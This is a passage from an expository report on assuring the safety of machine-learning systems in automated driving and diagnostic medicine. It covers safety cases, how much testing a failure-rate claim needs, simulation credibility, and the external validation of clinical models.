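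Explanation methods provided evidence for the safety case that accuracy alone could not. For example, clinicians could check whether the model was relying on medically sensible signs or on an accident of the data, such as a measurement that nurses take only when they already expect to remove the tube. A model that relied on such an accident might do very well in tests and fail in another hospital. The study concluded that explanation methods are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety. A model can use all the right inputs and still combine them badly, and an explanation only approximates what the model does.

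Jia and colleagues treat the Paige software's tissue map as an explanation that helps the pathologist check the result, yet three of their eight hazards are faults in the map. An explanation that people rely on needs its own evidence, and the most worrying case is a convincing explanation that is wrong.

Explanations have a smaller role in driving, because no driver has time to study why a car is about to brake. SMIRK's models produce no explanations. Borg and colleagues wanted assessors of the safety case to be able to understand the system, and explanations could help them look for mistakes before release. In medicine, explanations can help assessors too, but clinicians can also use them every day as a safety control.

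### Confirmation bias and the lack of proof

Critics object that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the Nimrod's lengthy safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

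In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, that there was little evidence they worked, and that engineers should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe. It would be hard to run a fair experiment on whether safety cases work, because serious accidents are rare, no two products are alike, and companies that write good safety cases may be more careful in other ways.

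Supporters can reply that AMLAS already includes some of what Leveson wanted. It starts from hazards, its testers are supposed to search for difficult cases, and they must be independent of the developers. Teams can also write objections into the argument and require someone to answer them. The alternative, following a list of prescribed methods, can also encourage box-ticking. Many of the methods that ISO 26262 recommends don't work on a neural network, so a maker needs some way to justify what it does instead.

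The case studies support both sides. SMIRK's reviewers found missing requirements, which is the kind of benefit that supporters promise, but they were inspecting a requirements document and might have done equally well without a safety case. The Paige analysis lists the same controls for nearly every hazard: test the model, train the pathologists and tell them to make the final decision. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully evaluate how well the pathologists and the software work together, but a reader who saw only the orderly diagram could easily overestimate how much anyone knew.

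There is also little independent evidence about AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues say that they are still evaluating it and that the published studies give some evidence that it is applicable. The studies show that capable teams can complete the stages in both domains and sometimes find mistakes as they do so. None of them compares a product assured with AMLAS to a similar one assured without it, so they can't show that the method prevents accidents.

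The objection is a good reason for a regulator not to accept a well-drawn argument as evidence in itself. It seems a weaker reason to abandon safety cases. Without a safety case, the maker still has to decide that the evidence is good enough, and outsiders have a harder time finding out why. The usefulness of a safety case depends largely on whether the assessor has the time, skill and authority to reject the argument.

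### Large pretrained models

AMLAS was designed for models with a narrow task. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional ML, such as networks that classify images, and not with large language models. The existing templates would be difficult to use, for example, for a model that drafts biopsy reports, or for a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into the movements of a car.

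In the second stage, testers must be able to count errors. They can count missed pedestrians, but a model-written report can be wrong in many ways, from a false Gleason score to a sentence that is accurate but misleading. Clinicians could list the dangerous errors, much as they did for sepsis, but the list would have to cover everything the model might write. For the car, the team can count collisions and near misses, but these counts are less useful for finding what caused the mistake.

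The data stage is a bigger problem for a maker that adapts someone else's pretrained model. The maker may not know what data the model was trained on, so it can't show that those data were relevant, complete or accurately labelled. It may also be unable to show that the verification data are new to the model. If the original training included the old driving videos or published medical cases used for verification, the model might do well partly because it memorised them. Fresh data would help, but in medicine that means waiting for new patients and getting permission to use their records.

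Hawkins and colleagues note that other components can reduce the burden on the ML component. Carmakers have an advantage here because ordinary code can check much of what a driving model proposes to do. It can block a command to steer off the road or drive into an object that the radar has detected. The safety argument can then rest partly on that code. Some clinical software allows the same approach. For example, a fixed limit could stop a language model from recommending ten times the normal dose of a drug. But no simple rule can detect that a fluent summary of a patient's history has left out a detail that should have changed the treatment, and the doctor reading it may have no reason to suspect the omission.

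## Statistical reasoning: how much testing a safety claim needs

Most safety cases depend on a number, such as the share of pedestrians that a detector may miss or the deaths per hour that a car may cause. The amount of testing needed to support that number depends mainly on how rare the failure is. A hospital can use a few hundred patients to measure the rate of an error that occurs in one case out of ten, but a carmaker can't do enough driving before release to show that its car causes no more than one death in ten million hours.

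### The rule of three

Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate per trial is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

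*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. To show a rate below *p* at the same confidence level, a team needs about 3/*p* trials with no failures.

The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that has passed is 95% likely to meet the bound. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten images of the same pedestrian taken within a second are not ten independent trials, and neither are ten slides from one patient's biopsy.

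### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier, a maker would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

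Showing that a vehicle meets the EU's indicative limit of 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour requires about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles working ten hours a day would need more than eight years to drive that long. The robotaxi company Waymo reached 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). It accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, not by testing before release.

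The required distance depends on which human drivers the maker chooses for comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate for 2022 at about 1.34 per 100 million miles, which would shorten the test from 275 million miles to about 224 million because a higher death rate is easier to beat. The UN's competent and careful driver is a harder target. If such a driver were involved in half as many deaths as the average one, the test would double from 275 million miles to 550 million.

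The amount of testing needed also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car supplier Continental, points out that ISO 21448 sets no minimum level and uses 67% in its own example. At 67%, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 1.1, and at 99% it becomes 4.6. A maker can therefore cut its test to a quarter of the length by lowering the confidence level, without improving the car, so an assessor should check the confidence level before the mileage.

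### Why showing an improvement takes far more

Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the 275-million-mile test, with only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. The chance is 5% for a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers and 74% for one that is ten times as safe.

The maker could plan a longer test that allows one death, which would take about 435 million miles, but it has to choose that rule in advance. If it extends the test only after a death, it gives a dangerous car a second chance to pass by luck. Some statistical methods let a team check the results repeatedly and correct for the repeated checks. Betschinske and colleagues found that, at 99% confidence, the best-known of these methods could be shorter than the zero-failure test only if it wrongly rejected more than about 92% of systems that met the design target.

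The number of deaths also varies by chance, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect. If a fleet has 100 deaths on average over some distance, the actual count will typically vary by about ten, the square root of 100. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive over 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it at 95% confidence. Over that distance, the automated cars would have about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124, a difference just large enough to detect. For cars that are 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

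| What the maker wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures are optimistic because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known and fixed. The rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. The result of a ten-year comparison may therefore be about drivers and cars that have since changed.

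Road testing can quickly expose a dangerous car, but it becomes less informative as the car gets safer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track and found about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, a team could measure the crash rate to within 20% in about 32,000 miles.

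#### Using what engineers already believe

Bayesian statistics may shorten the test. The engineer starts with a prior, a description of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the required test length matches the rule of three. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, puts more weight on rates close to zero. It replaces the 3 with about 1.9, which shortens the test from 275 million miles to 176 million.

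The car is the same in both cases, so Betschinske and colleagues rightly conclude that a change of prior cannot by itself justify less testing. A prior based on evidence is more defensible. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reworks the RAND calculation with a cautious method that uses only a few prior claims and assumes the worst about everything else. In its example, the maker needs substantially fewer miles without a death. But the maker must then defend those claims, perhaps with results from an earlier model, which a small software change can make misleading.

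### Counting patients who have the disease

Developers of diagnostic software usually start with two rates. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Suppose a maker expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to estimate it to within five percentage points. With *n* diseased patients, the 95% margin of error is

*d* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

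Setting *p* to 0.9 and *d* to 0.05 gives *n* = 1.96² × 0.09 / 0.05², or about 139 patients.

Only patients with the disease count towards this total. In a screening programme where 0.6% of people have the disease, the maker would have to screen about 23,000 people to find 139 who have it. A regional programme could run a study that large. If half the patients have the disease, as might happen among men referred for a prostate biopsy, testing 278 patients is enough.

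A margin of five points can leave a wide range of possible harm. At a sensitivity of 85%, the system would miss 15 cancers in 100, three times the five it would miss at 95%. Reducing the margin to one point takes 25 times as many patients, or nearly 3,500 with the disease, and finding them means screening 576,000 people. A maker that wants a margin of five points for each ethnic group or type of scanner needs about 139 patients with the disease for each one.

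In the earlier invented example, the biopsy reader could miss cancer in no more than 4% of the men who had it if pathologists made their own diagnosis first, and 0.4% if they did not. By the rule of three, the maker would need to test it on about 75 men with cancer to support the first limit and 750 to support the second, with no misses. Either test is possible before release. The motorway scenario in Werling and colleagues' example allows one failure in two million encounters, so a test of the whole system would need six million encounters with no failures.

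#### Enriched samples

Makers rarely screen 23,000 people just to test software. They can instead collect an enriched sample, a set of stored cases in which disease is much more common than in practice, for example 139 people with cancer and 139 without. Enrichment doesn't distort sensitivity or specificity as long as the diseased cases resemble diseased patients in general and the healthy cases resemble healthy ones.

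A sample in which half the people have the condition distorts the share of alarms that are correct. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, nine out of ten alarms in that sample are correct. In the screening programme, 1,000 people would produce about five correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only one alarm in 19 would be correct. The maker has to recalculate this figure for the place where doctors will use the software.

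Choosing the wrong cases is harder to correct. Suppose software finds 98% of large tumours and 75% of small ones, and patients have equal numbers of each. Its true sensitivity is 86.5%. If the maker tests it on an archive with four large tumours for every small one, the measured sensitivity will be 93.4%. The maker can reweight the results if it knows the true mix of sizes. But reweighting can't account for cancers that doctors missed, which may be the ones they most need help finding, because the archive may list those patients as healthy.

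Carmakers can enrich their tests too. They might send cars to difficult junctions, then reduce the weight of each result in proportion to how much they over-represented such driving. Betschinske and colleagues call this potentially quantifiable but found no published attempt to use it to shorten a road test. Nobody knows how to calculate the weights reliably for a drive through a city, because the relevant factors include road layout, weather and everyone else's behaviour, whereas a medical team can describe its sample by disease, tumour size, age and a few other factors.

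### Splitting the risk into scenarios

Engineers can avoid much of the mileage by breaking a rare event into more common steps and measuring each one. For automatic emergency braking, ISO 21448 gives an example that compares ghost braking with the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Most ghost braking does not lead to a collision. If one episode in ten does, the acceptable rate of ghost braking is ten times the acceptable rate of collisions, so a test that counts episodes needs only a tenth of the distance.

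The risk budgets described earlier apply the same idea to each dangerous scenario in automated driving. Suppose a car meets a certain kind of obstacle 0.01 times an hour, fails to detect it in one encounter out of 10,000, and each miss causes 0.1 deaths on average. The risk is

0.01 × 10<sup>-4</sup> × 0.1 = 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour.

The first number can come from cars already on the road and the last from accident statistics, so only the middle one requires tests of the new system. About 30,000 encounters without a miss would support that number, by the rule of three. Waiting for that many in ordinary traffic would take three million hours, but engineers can stage many of them on a track or use recordings.

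This scenario alone would use up the EU's whole limit, but the maker has to add up the risks of all scenarios within the ODD, as *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes. If 100 scenarios shared the limit equally, each would be allowed 10<sup>-9</sup>, and this one would need three million clean encounters instead of 30,000.

Werling and colleagues reduce that number by testing each sensor in their three-sensor design separately. In one example, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians, respectively, in 1,000 encounters. If misses are independent, the car fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. To get the same estimate by testing the complete system, the team would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

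The calculation uses an average estimate for each sensor, (failures + 1)/(encounters + 2), rather than an upper bound. If none of the sensors had missed anything, the averages would give about three system failures per million encounters, while upper bounds from the rule of three would give 27. Using three upper bounds at once is pessimistic, since the sensors are unlikely to all be that bad, but the averages leave no margin for an unlucky sample.

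Betschinske and colleagues explain how to combine bounds properly. If a maker multiplies two upper bounds that each have 95% confidence, either could be wrong 5% of the time, so the product is guaranteed only 90% confidence. With three bounds, the guarantee falls to 85%. To keep 95% overall, the maker needs about 98.3% confidence for each of the three. In a zero-failure test, this requires about a third more testing, a modest increase compared with the mileage saved.

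### Where the multiplication goes wrong

#### Errors with a shared cause

In the three-sensor design, each sensor could miss one obstacle in 2,450 and the system would still meet its target of one in two million, as long as the misses were independent. If just 1% of one sensor's misses also affected another, these shared misses would occur about once in 245,000 encounters, eight times the target rate. A test of a few thousand encounters could measure each sensor's miss rate, but it would probably contain no shared misses. It would therefore be far too small to check whether the misses are independent, which must be true for the individual miss rates to support the safety claim.

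Werling and colleagues give realistic causes of dependence. Radar and lidar can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background. Rain makes obstacles harder to detect and the road slippery, so a late detection is more likely just when the car needs more room to stop. Suppose it rains in a tenth of encounters, and that in rain misses are 11 times as common and 3.5 times as deadly. Multiplying the averages for all weather would then underestimate the risk by nearly half.

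Their framework tries to represent such links with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which others. For the vehicle stopped partly in the lane, a computer draws the approaching car's speed and the stopped vehicle's position and angle from fleet data, then uses these values to draw a detection distance for each sensor. It calculates when the car brakes, how fast it hits the stopped vehicle and how likely a serious injury is. In an illustrative run of 100,000 draws, this scenario alone caused severe or fatal injuries at more than seven times the rate the example gives for human drivers in all scenarios. The engineers traced most of the risk to the car's speed and limited how much faster it could drive than the traffic in the next lane.

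Such a model is probably best used to find a dangerous design before anyone drives it. It is weaker as proof that a design is safe. The simulation's reported margin of error, about 20%, accounts only for randomness in the draws. More draws would shrink that margin but would not reveal a shared cause missing from the diagram.

Medicine has the same problem when a clinician checks the software. If the software misses 4% of cancers and a pathologist misses 5%, multiplying the two rates gives 0.2% missed by both. But tiny or unusual tumours are hard for both, so the true figure could be as high as 4%. The software's maker can test the combination directly, because about 1,500 patients with cancer are enough to support the 0.2% figure if none of the cancers is missed by both. A carmaker usually can't test its combined system on enough encounters.

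#### Scenarios that nobody listed

The sum covers only the scenarios on the engineers' list. A scenario they missed might occur once every 100,000 hours and kill someone one time in ten. It would add 10<sup>-6</sup> deaths per hour, ten times the EU limit. By the rule of three, a development fleet would have to drive 300,000 hours to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

Liu and colleagues found several unsafe scenarios in their tests that they had not known about, which is hardly surprising given how unreliable their system was. In a better system, such scenarios would be rarer and take more testing to find. The chance of finding them is a strong reason to keep driving on real roads even when the main safety argument relies on scenarios. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it.

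#### Software that keeps changing

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Lorenzo Strigini making this point about the RAND argument, which also assumes that people keep using the car in the same way. A change to the code therefore invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles, as *Certified Control* (2021) states. No company would freeze its software for 12.5 years to finish a test, and leaving a known fault in place to protect the statistics would be irresponsible.

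Splitting the risk makes this less of a problem. Werling and colleagues record the raw sensor data from their track experiments so they can run each new version of the software on the same encounters. How often an obstacle appears doesn't depend on the software version, so that number may also remain valid. A new camera would still require new recordings, and a change in how the car drives could alter which situations it gets into. A maker of diagnostic software can also rerun stored cases, and has the advantage that a new version doesn't change the tumour in an old slide.

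### Rare harm and slow harm

Road deaths are easy to identify but too rare for a manufacturer to measure their rate before release. Diagnostic errors are common enough to count, provided someone establishes which patients had the disease. It is much harder to find out whether reducing these errors improves patients' health.

If new software raises the sensitivity of the screening programme from 85% to 90%, it finds about seven more cancers among 23,000 people. If finding them earlier saves one patient in ten, the software prevents fewer than one death. If a fifth of people with this cancer would otherwise die of it within ten years, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference in deaths would need roughly 20 million people in each group and ten years of follow-up. A trial that measures deaths is therefore as impractical as driving 11 billion miles.

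Regulators accept better diagnosis as a benefit, so device makers can usually measure sensitivity instead of running a clinical trial of health outcomes. This is reasonable where doctors already know that early treatment works. It is less convincing if the extra cancers the device detects grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, and a trial may then be necessary.

Carmakers could use ordinary crashes in a similar way. Driving 1.6 million miles without one would show that a car has no more reported crashes per mile than human drivers do. Among human drivers, there is about one death for every 174 reported crashes. But an automated car might avoid nearly all minor collisions and still occasionally drive into a pedestrian at full speed. Its ratio of crashes to deaths could be quite different from that of human drivers, and measuring it would again require hundreds of millions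 of miles.

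## Tests before release: datasets, simulation and retrospective studies

Carmakers test driving systems largely in situations they set up, while makers of diagnostic software test largely on cases from past patients. In both domains, tests support a safety claim only if they resemble real use, no matter how many are run. A pedestrian detector can pass a million simulated encounters because the simulated pedestrians are too easy to see, and a cancer model can do well on 10,000 slides because the slides all came from the same scanner as its training data.

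### From recorded drives to public roads

Tests of a driving system usually start with recordings. Cars collect camera, radar and lidar data in ordinary traffic, people label the objects in the data, and engineers count how many of those objects the model finds. They can repeat this overnight for each new version of the software. But the recording doesn't change in response to the software, so if the software brakes where the original car kept going, the next image still shows the view as if it hadn't braked. Engineers call this an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change its next sensor inputs. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, points out that tests on recorded inputs and tests of the whole driving loop can give different results about which inputs cause failures.

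For closed-loop tests, engineers build a catalogue of scenarios from driving logs, crash reports and their own hazard analysis. One scenario might be a child running out from behind a parked van. The engineers give each quantity in the scenario a range, such as 20 to 50 km/h for the car's speed, and pick one value from each range to define a test. With ten values each for the car's speed, the child's speed, the distance and the light, this one scenario produces 10,000 tests, so the engineers have to run most of them in simulation. They then repeat a small selection on a track with a dummy child, and finally send the car onto public roads with a trained driver who can take over.

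Other tests combine simulation with parts of the real system. In a software-in-the-loop test, the car's driving software runs in a simulated world. A hardware-in-the-loop test adds physical parts, such as the car's computer. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives while its sensors receive simulated traffic.

Passing a scenario can involve much more than avoiding a collision. In its UN session reports, GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a study that drew up 398 criteria to check that an automated driving system (ADS) obeys traffic rules within its operational design domain (ODD). The study used simulation, closed tracks and real roads to cover the criteria.

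Regulation No. 185 requires assessors to check that the three kinds of test together provide enough coverage to support the safety case, according to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* by Foretellix, a company that sells testing software. This is sensible because no track can stage every situation, but it means the most dangerous situations may be tested only in simulation.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles does not allow approval to rest solely on simulation. The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, wherever they fall within the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). In one test, the car keeps its lane for at least five minutes while another vehicle swerves ahead of it. In another, set in a parking facility, a pedestrian dummy comes out from behind an obstruction at 5 km/h. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, distance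 and other values, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the car to the test.

### Whether to believe the simulator

A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because real failures don't appear in it. Faults in the simulator itself can also cause false alarms, which lead engineers to spend time fixing problems that the car doesn't have.

A small difference between simulation and reality can change whether the car hits the child. Suppose the car in the van scenario drives at 50 km/h, and the simulated camera recognises the child from 18 metres away. The car takes 0.3 seconds to start braking and then slows by 8 metres per second every second. It travels 16.2 metres before stopping, 1.8 metres short of the child. If the real camera takes 0.2 seconds longer to recognise a child in the van's shadow, the car hits her at about 14 km/h.

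Some simulations leave out this delay. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, lets carmakers assume perfect perception in version 0.9 of its virtual testing protocol for crash avoidance. That is a reasonable way to check whether a car brakes in time at many speeds, but it does not test the ML component that has to detect the child.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured the gap between simulated and real-world tests in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They drove a small model car around two indoor tracks with fixed obstacles, and ran matching tests in a virtual copy of the car and the rooms. They also tried two mixed set-ups. In one, the real car moved around the track but its software received only simulated images. In the other, the software received real images with virtual obstacles added. They ran hundreds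 of tests on both a modular driving system and an end-to-end one.

Pure simulation underestimated how much the car's behaviour varied, because the virtual car moved too perfectly. Using the real car with simulated images made the movement realistic but left the images too clean. Adding virtual obstacles to real images came closest to real driving and was the only alternative that reproduced the real system's failures. Differences in what the sensors saw affected the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved. This is a problem for testing ML components, because perception is the part that depends on them most. The tests used a model car avoiding stationary objects indoors, which is very different from a full-sized car in city traffic, so the ranking of the methods is more useful than the size of the differences between them.

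The wider research doesn't yet supply the missing numbers. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported more than one family of measures, such as sensor data and driving behaviour. Even reporting more than one is not enough to establish which differences would turn a pass into a fail. The review covers peer-reviewed publications, so carmakers may have better unpublished evidence.

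#### What the rules ask of a simulator

Under the EU text, a maker has to show that its simulation is credible in five respects: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users have the right training, and whether it suits the ODD. The maker compares simulated and physical results on measures such as the detection rate or the moment braking begins. It also identifies the inputs that affect the results most, estimates the uncertainty and adds safety margins where necessary. The maker records all of this in a "simulation handbook". The authority reviews the handbook and may also run its own physical tests.

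The regulation doesn't specify how closely simulation must match reality. The maker proposes a figure and justifies it for the purpose of the test. A single figure for all tests would be hard to choose because the acceptable error depends on the scenario. A simulator in which braking starts within 0.1 seconds of the real moment on average is good enough for a scenario with two seconds to spare. In the van example the car has only 0.13 seconds to spare, so the same simulator could easily give the wrong answer.

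A harder problem is that simulation is most useful for situations too dangerous to stage, where nobody can compare it with reality. The regulation requires makers to choose enough comparison scenarios to ensure that the simulator will perform the same way outside them, but no finite set of comparisons can prove that. Engineers can check the parts separately, for instance the camera model with a dummy in low sun and the brake model on a wet road, but they still have to argue that the parts remain accurate when combined. Ullrich and colleagues therefore want testing to move gradually from simulation back to the real world, with both the simulator and the driving system improved along the way.

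GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a May draft of the UN guidance, which also includes frameworks for simulation credibility and advice on confirmatory testing, in which an authority checks the maker's claims itself. The draft creates no new obligations. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), the European Commission suggests that assessors consider the ODD and the safety case when choosing these tests, and that they may run them virtually if the simulator can support them. If an authority used the maker's own simulator, a fault in the simulator could give both of them the same wrong result. Some physical tests therefore seem necessary, at least in the scenarios where the maker claims the smallest safety margins.

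ISO also has guidelines for qualifying virtual test environments, but they don't cover validating individual sensor or vehicle models, which is a large part of the difficulty.

### Stored cases and new hospitals

Makers of diagnostic software usually begin with a retrospective accuracy study. They collect past cases with known diagnoses, run the software on them and calculate its sensitivity and specificity. Each patient's data must go into either the training set or the test set, not both. If slides from one patient's biopsy end up in both sets, the model may do well on the test partly because it was trained on that patient's tissue.

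Training and test sets split from one hospital's data share the same scanner and way of preparing slides, even when they are split cleanly. In external validation, the team therefore tests the unchanged model on cases from elsewhere. *Integrating Genomics, Radiomics, and Pathomics in Oncology*, a scoping review of cancer research, found that external validation was relatively uncommon and that it often showed a drop in performance. Differences in patients, scanners and tissue stains can all contribute to the drop.

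*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) tested an interpretable model and several conventional ones, all trained on the same data, on images from Emory University and the company iCAD. The models judge whether a mass on a mammogram is malignant, and the interpretable one also shows the features behind its judgement. Every model, including the interpretable one, did worse on these images than on the original data, with an average fall of 0.12 in the area under the curve. This means that out of 100 pairs of one malignant and one benign mass, a typical model would put about 12 more in the wrong order.

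The size of the fall varies widely. The first three rows below come from *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review of six studies. The other three come from *NeuroPlast* (2026), which tested a new component for neural networks.

| Task | Measure | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading scans, with older trauma patients in the new data | Specificity | 94% | 70% |
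| Classifying prostate MRI scans | Area under the curve | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Image classification across different hospitals | Accuracy | 92.3% | 91.1% |
| Finding pneumonia on chest X-rays | Accuracy | 97.9% | 79.5% |
| Classifying skin lesions | Accuracy | 81.7% | 65.2% |
| Finding melanoma among those lesions | Sensitivity | 45.2% | 18.6% |

In the older trauma patients, sensitivity barely changed, but false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per 100 healthy people, so a doctor who checked every alarm would make five times as many unnecessary checks.

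The pneumonia model failed in a similar way. It learned from X-rays of children in Guangzhou. On images from a database compiled in Qatar and Bangladesh, it found 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but wrongly flagged about 41% of the normal ones. The area under the curve was 0.949, so the model still ranked most sick patients above most healthy ones. A hospital could probably remove many of the false alarms by raising the threshold, but it would need its own labelled cases to choose the new threshold. The 99.4% also needs checking, because the database reuses images from older public collections, so some of its pneumonia cases might have been in the training data.

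The melanoma model performed poorly even on images from the setting where it was developed, and it missed more than four in five melanomas in the Barcelona images. These are research models, not commercial products. But Vigeant, Tam and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* that recent analyses suggest FDA-cleared products may also perform significantly worse outside the settings where they were developed.

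#### When performance holds up

Some models perform well on patients from outside hospitals. *Clinical-grade AI model for molecular subtyping of endometrial cancer* reports an accuracy of 92% at one outside hospital and 93% at another, but those hospitals contributed only 83 and 35 patients. One of the four cancer types that the model is supposed to recognise occurred in only four patients in the smaller group, so missing one of them would have cut the model's sensitivity for that type to 75%.

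*Disease classification via interpretable machine learning based on multi-center routine coagulation test* describes models that did slightly better at two new hospitals than in the original tests. The models were trained on data from eight other hospitals, which may have made them less dependent on the practices of any one hospital. The sample was also enriched to include equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, which makes the share of correct alarms look higher than it would be in practice.

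The best model can also depend on the prediction task. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026), one model had a higher area under the curve than another at an outside hospital when predicting with no lead time (0.864 versus 0.818), but a lower one when predicting 72 hours ahead (0.631 versus 0.759). A maker that says its product "passed external validation" should therefore say for which task and at which hospitals.

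*TRIAGE*, a framework for reporting on clinical AI, calls for separate results from each site because an average can hide poor performance at one of them. If a model finds 95% of 900 cancers at a large hospital and 70% of 100 at a small one, its overall sensitivity is 92.5%. The framework also recommends testing on more recent patients, since scanners and clinical practice change even within one hospital.

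### What counts as the right answer

Testing a model requires trustworthy answers to compare its output with. A person can usually label a pedestrian in a camera image in seconds, and a second person can check the label. Labelling mistakes tend to occur in difficult images. If an annotator overlooks someone standing in the dark and the model detects them, the test counts a correct detection as a false alarm. A radar or lidar recording from the same moment can help show whether someone was there. Images from a simulator like SMIRK's don't need human annotators.

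Labels are less useful for judging how a car drives. When a van blocks the lane, stopping and steering around it may both be safe, so testers have to judge the result, such as how close the car came to anyone.

In medicine, testers check a model's output against a reference standard, which for cancer is often a biopsy. But doctors take biopsies mainly when they already suspect something, so a study limited to biopsied cases can overstate a model's sensitivity. Suppose 100 women have a cancerous breast mass. Doctors biopsy 90 of the masses and leave the other 10 because they look harmless. A model detects 81 of the 90 biopsied cancers but only 4 of the other 10. Its true sensitivity is 85%, but a study of the biopsied cases would report 90%.

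The same selection can make specificity look too low. If the model correctly clears 147 of the 210 benign masses that worried the doctors and 655 of the 690 that didn't, its true specificity is 89%, but a study limited to the 210 would report 70%. The external tests of the breast model used only masses that had a confirmed tissue diagnosis and that someone had already marked on the image. They therefore show how well the model judges suspicious masses, not how well it would find cancers in an ordinary screening clinic.

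Researchers can count a woman who had no biopsy as healthy if she has no cancer diagnosis two years after her mammogram. This takes time and misses slow-growing tumours, and some patients move away before the two years are up.

Sometimes the only reference is a panel of experts, as with the Gleason score. Suppose the panel is wrong in 5 cases out of 100. A perfect model would score 95%, and a model that copied the panel's mistakes would score 100%. A majority vote hides this problem because it records a two-to-one split the same way as a unanimous decision. Researchers can at least report the disputed cases separately, and these are probably also the cases in which a pathologist would most want help.

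One advantage of stored cases is that the software cannot have influenced the original diagnoses if doctors made them before it existed. Once hospitals use the software every day, their new diagnoses become a less independent reference for testing the next version.

### Why there are few simulated patients

Simulation has a large role in testing cars, partly because testers can't crash cars into real pedestrians. It also works fairly well because engineers understand how cars move and how light reaches a camera. The most important reason is that a car's actions change what happens next. Recordings can't show what would have happened if the car had braked a second earlier, so testers have to simulate the rest of the scene.

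Software that reads biopsy slides doesn't change them, so its maker can test it on stored images, which are exactly what it would have received, without harming anyone. Simulated slides would be poorer than the real ones the hospital already has, and hard to make because nobody has a complete description of how every prostate cancer looks. A program trained on existing slides to generate new ones will tend to leave out rare tumours missing from those slides, which are the ones the maker most needs.

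Software that recommends treatment is more like a car in that it is hard to test on old data. If the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, suggests a different dose from the one a patient received, the records can't show what that dose would have done. For automated insulin delivery, however, FDA agreed in 2008 that developers could test their systems on simulated patients instead of animals. The simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, contained 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, whose blood sugar responded to food and insulin. Adults, adolescents and children were represented in equal numbers. Developers still had to test their systems on people afterwards. Sepsis would be much harder to simulate because it affects many organs at once and doctors understand it less well.

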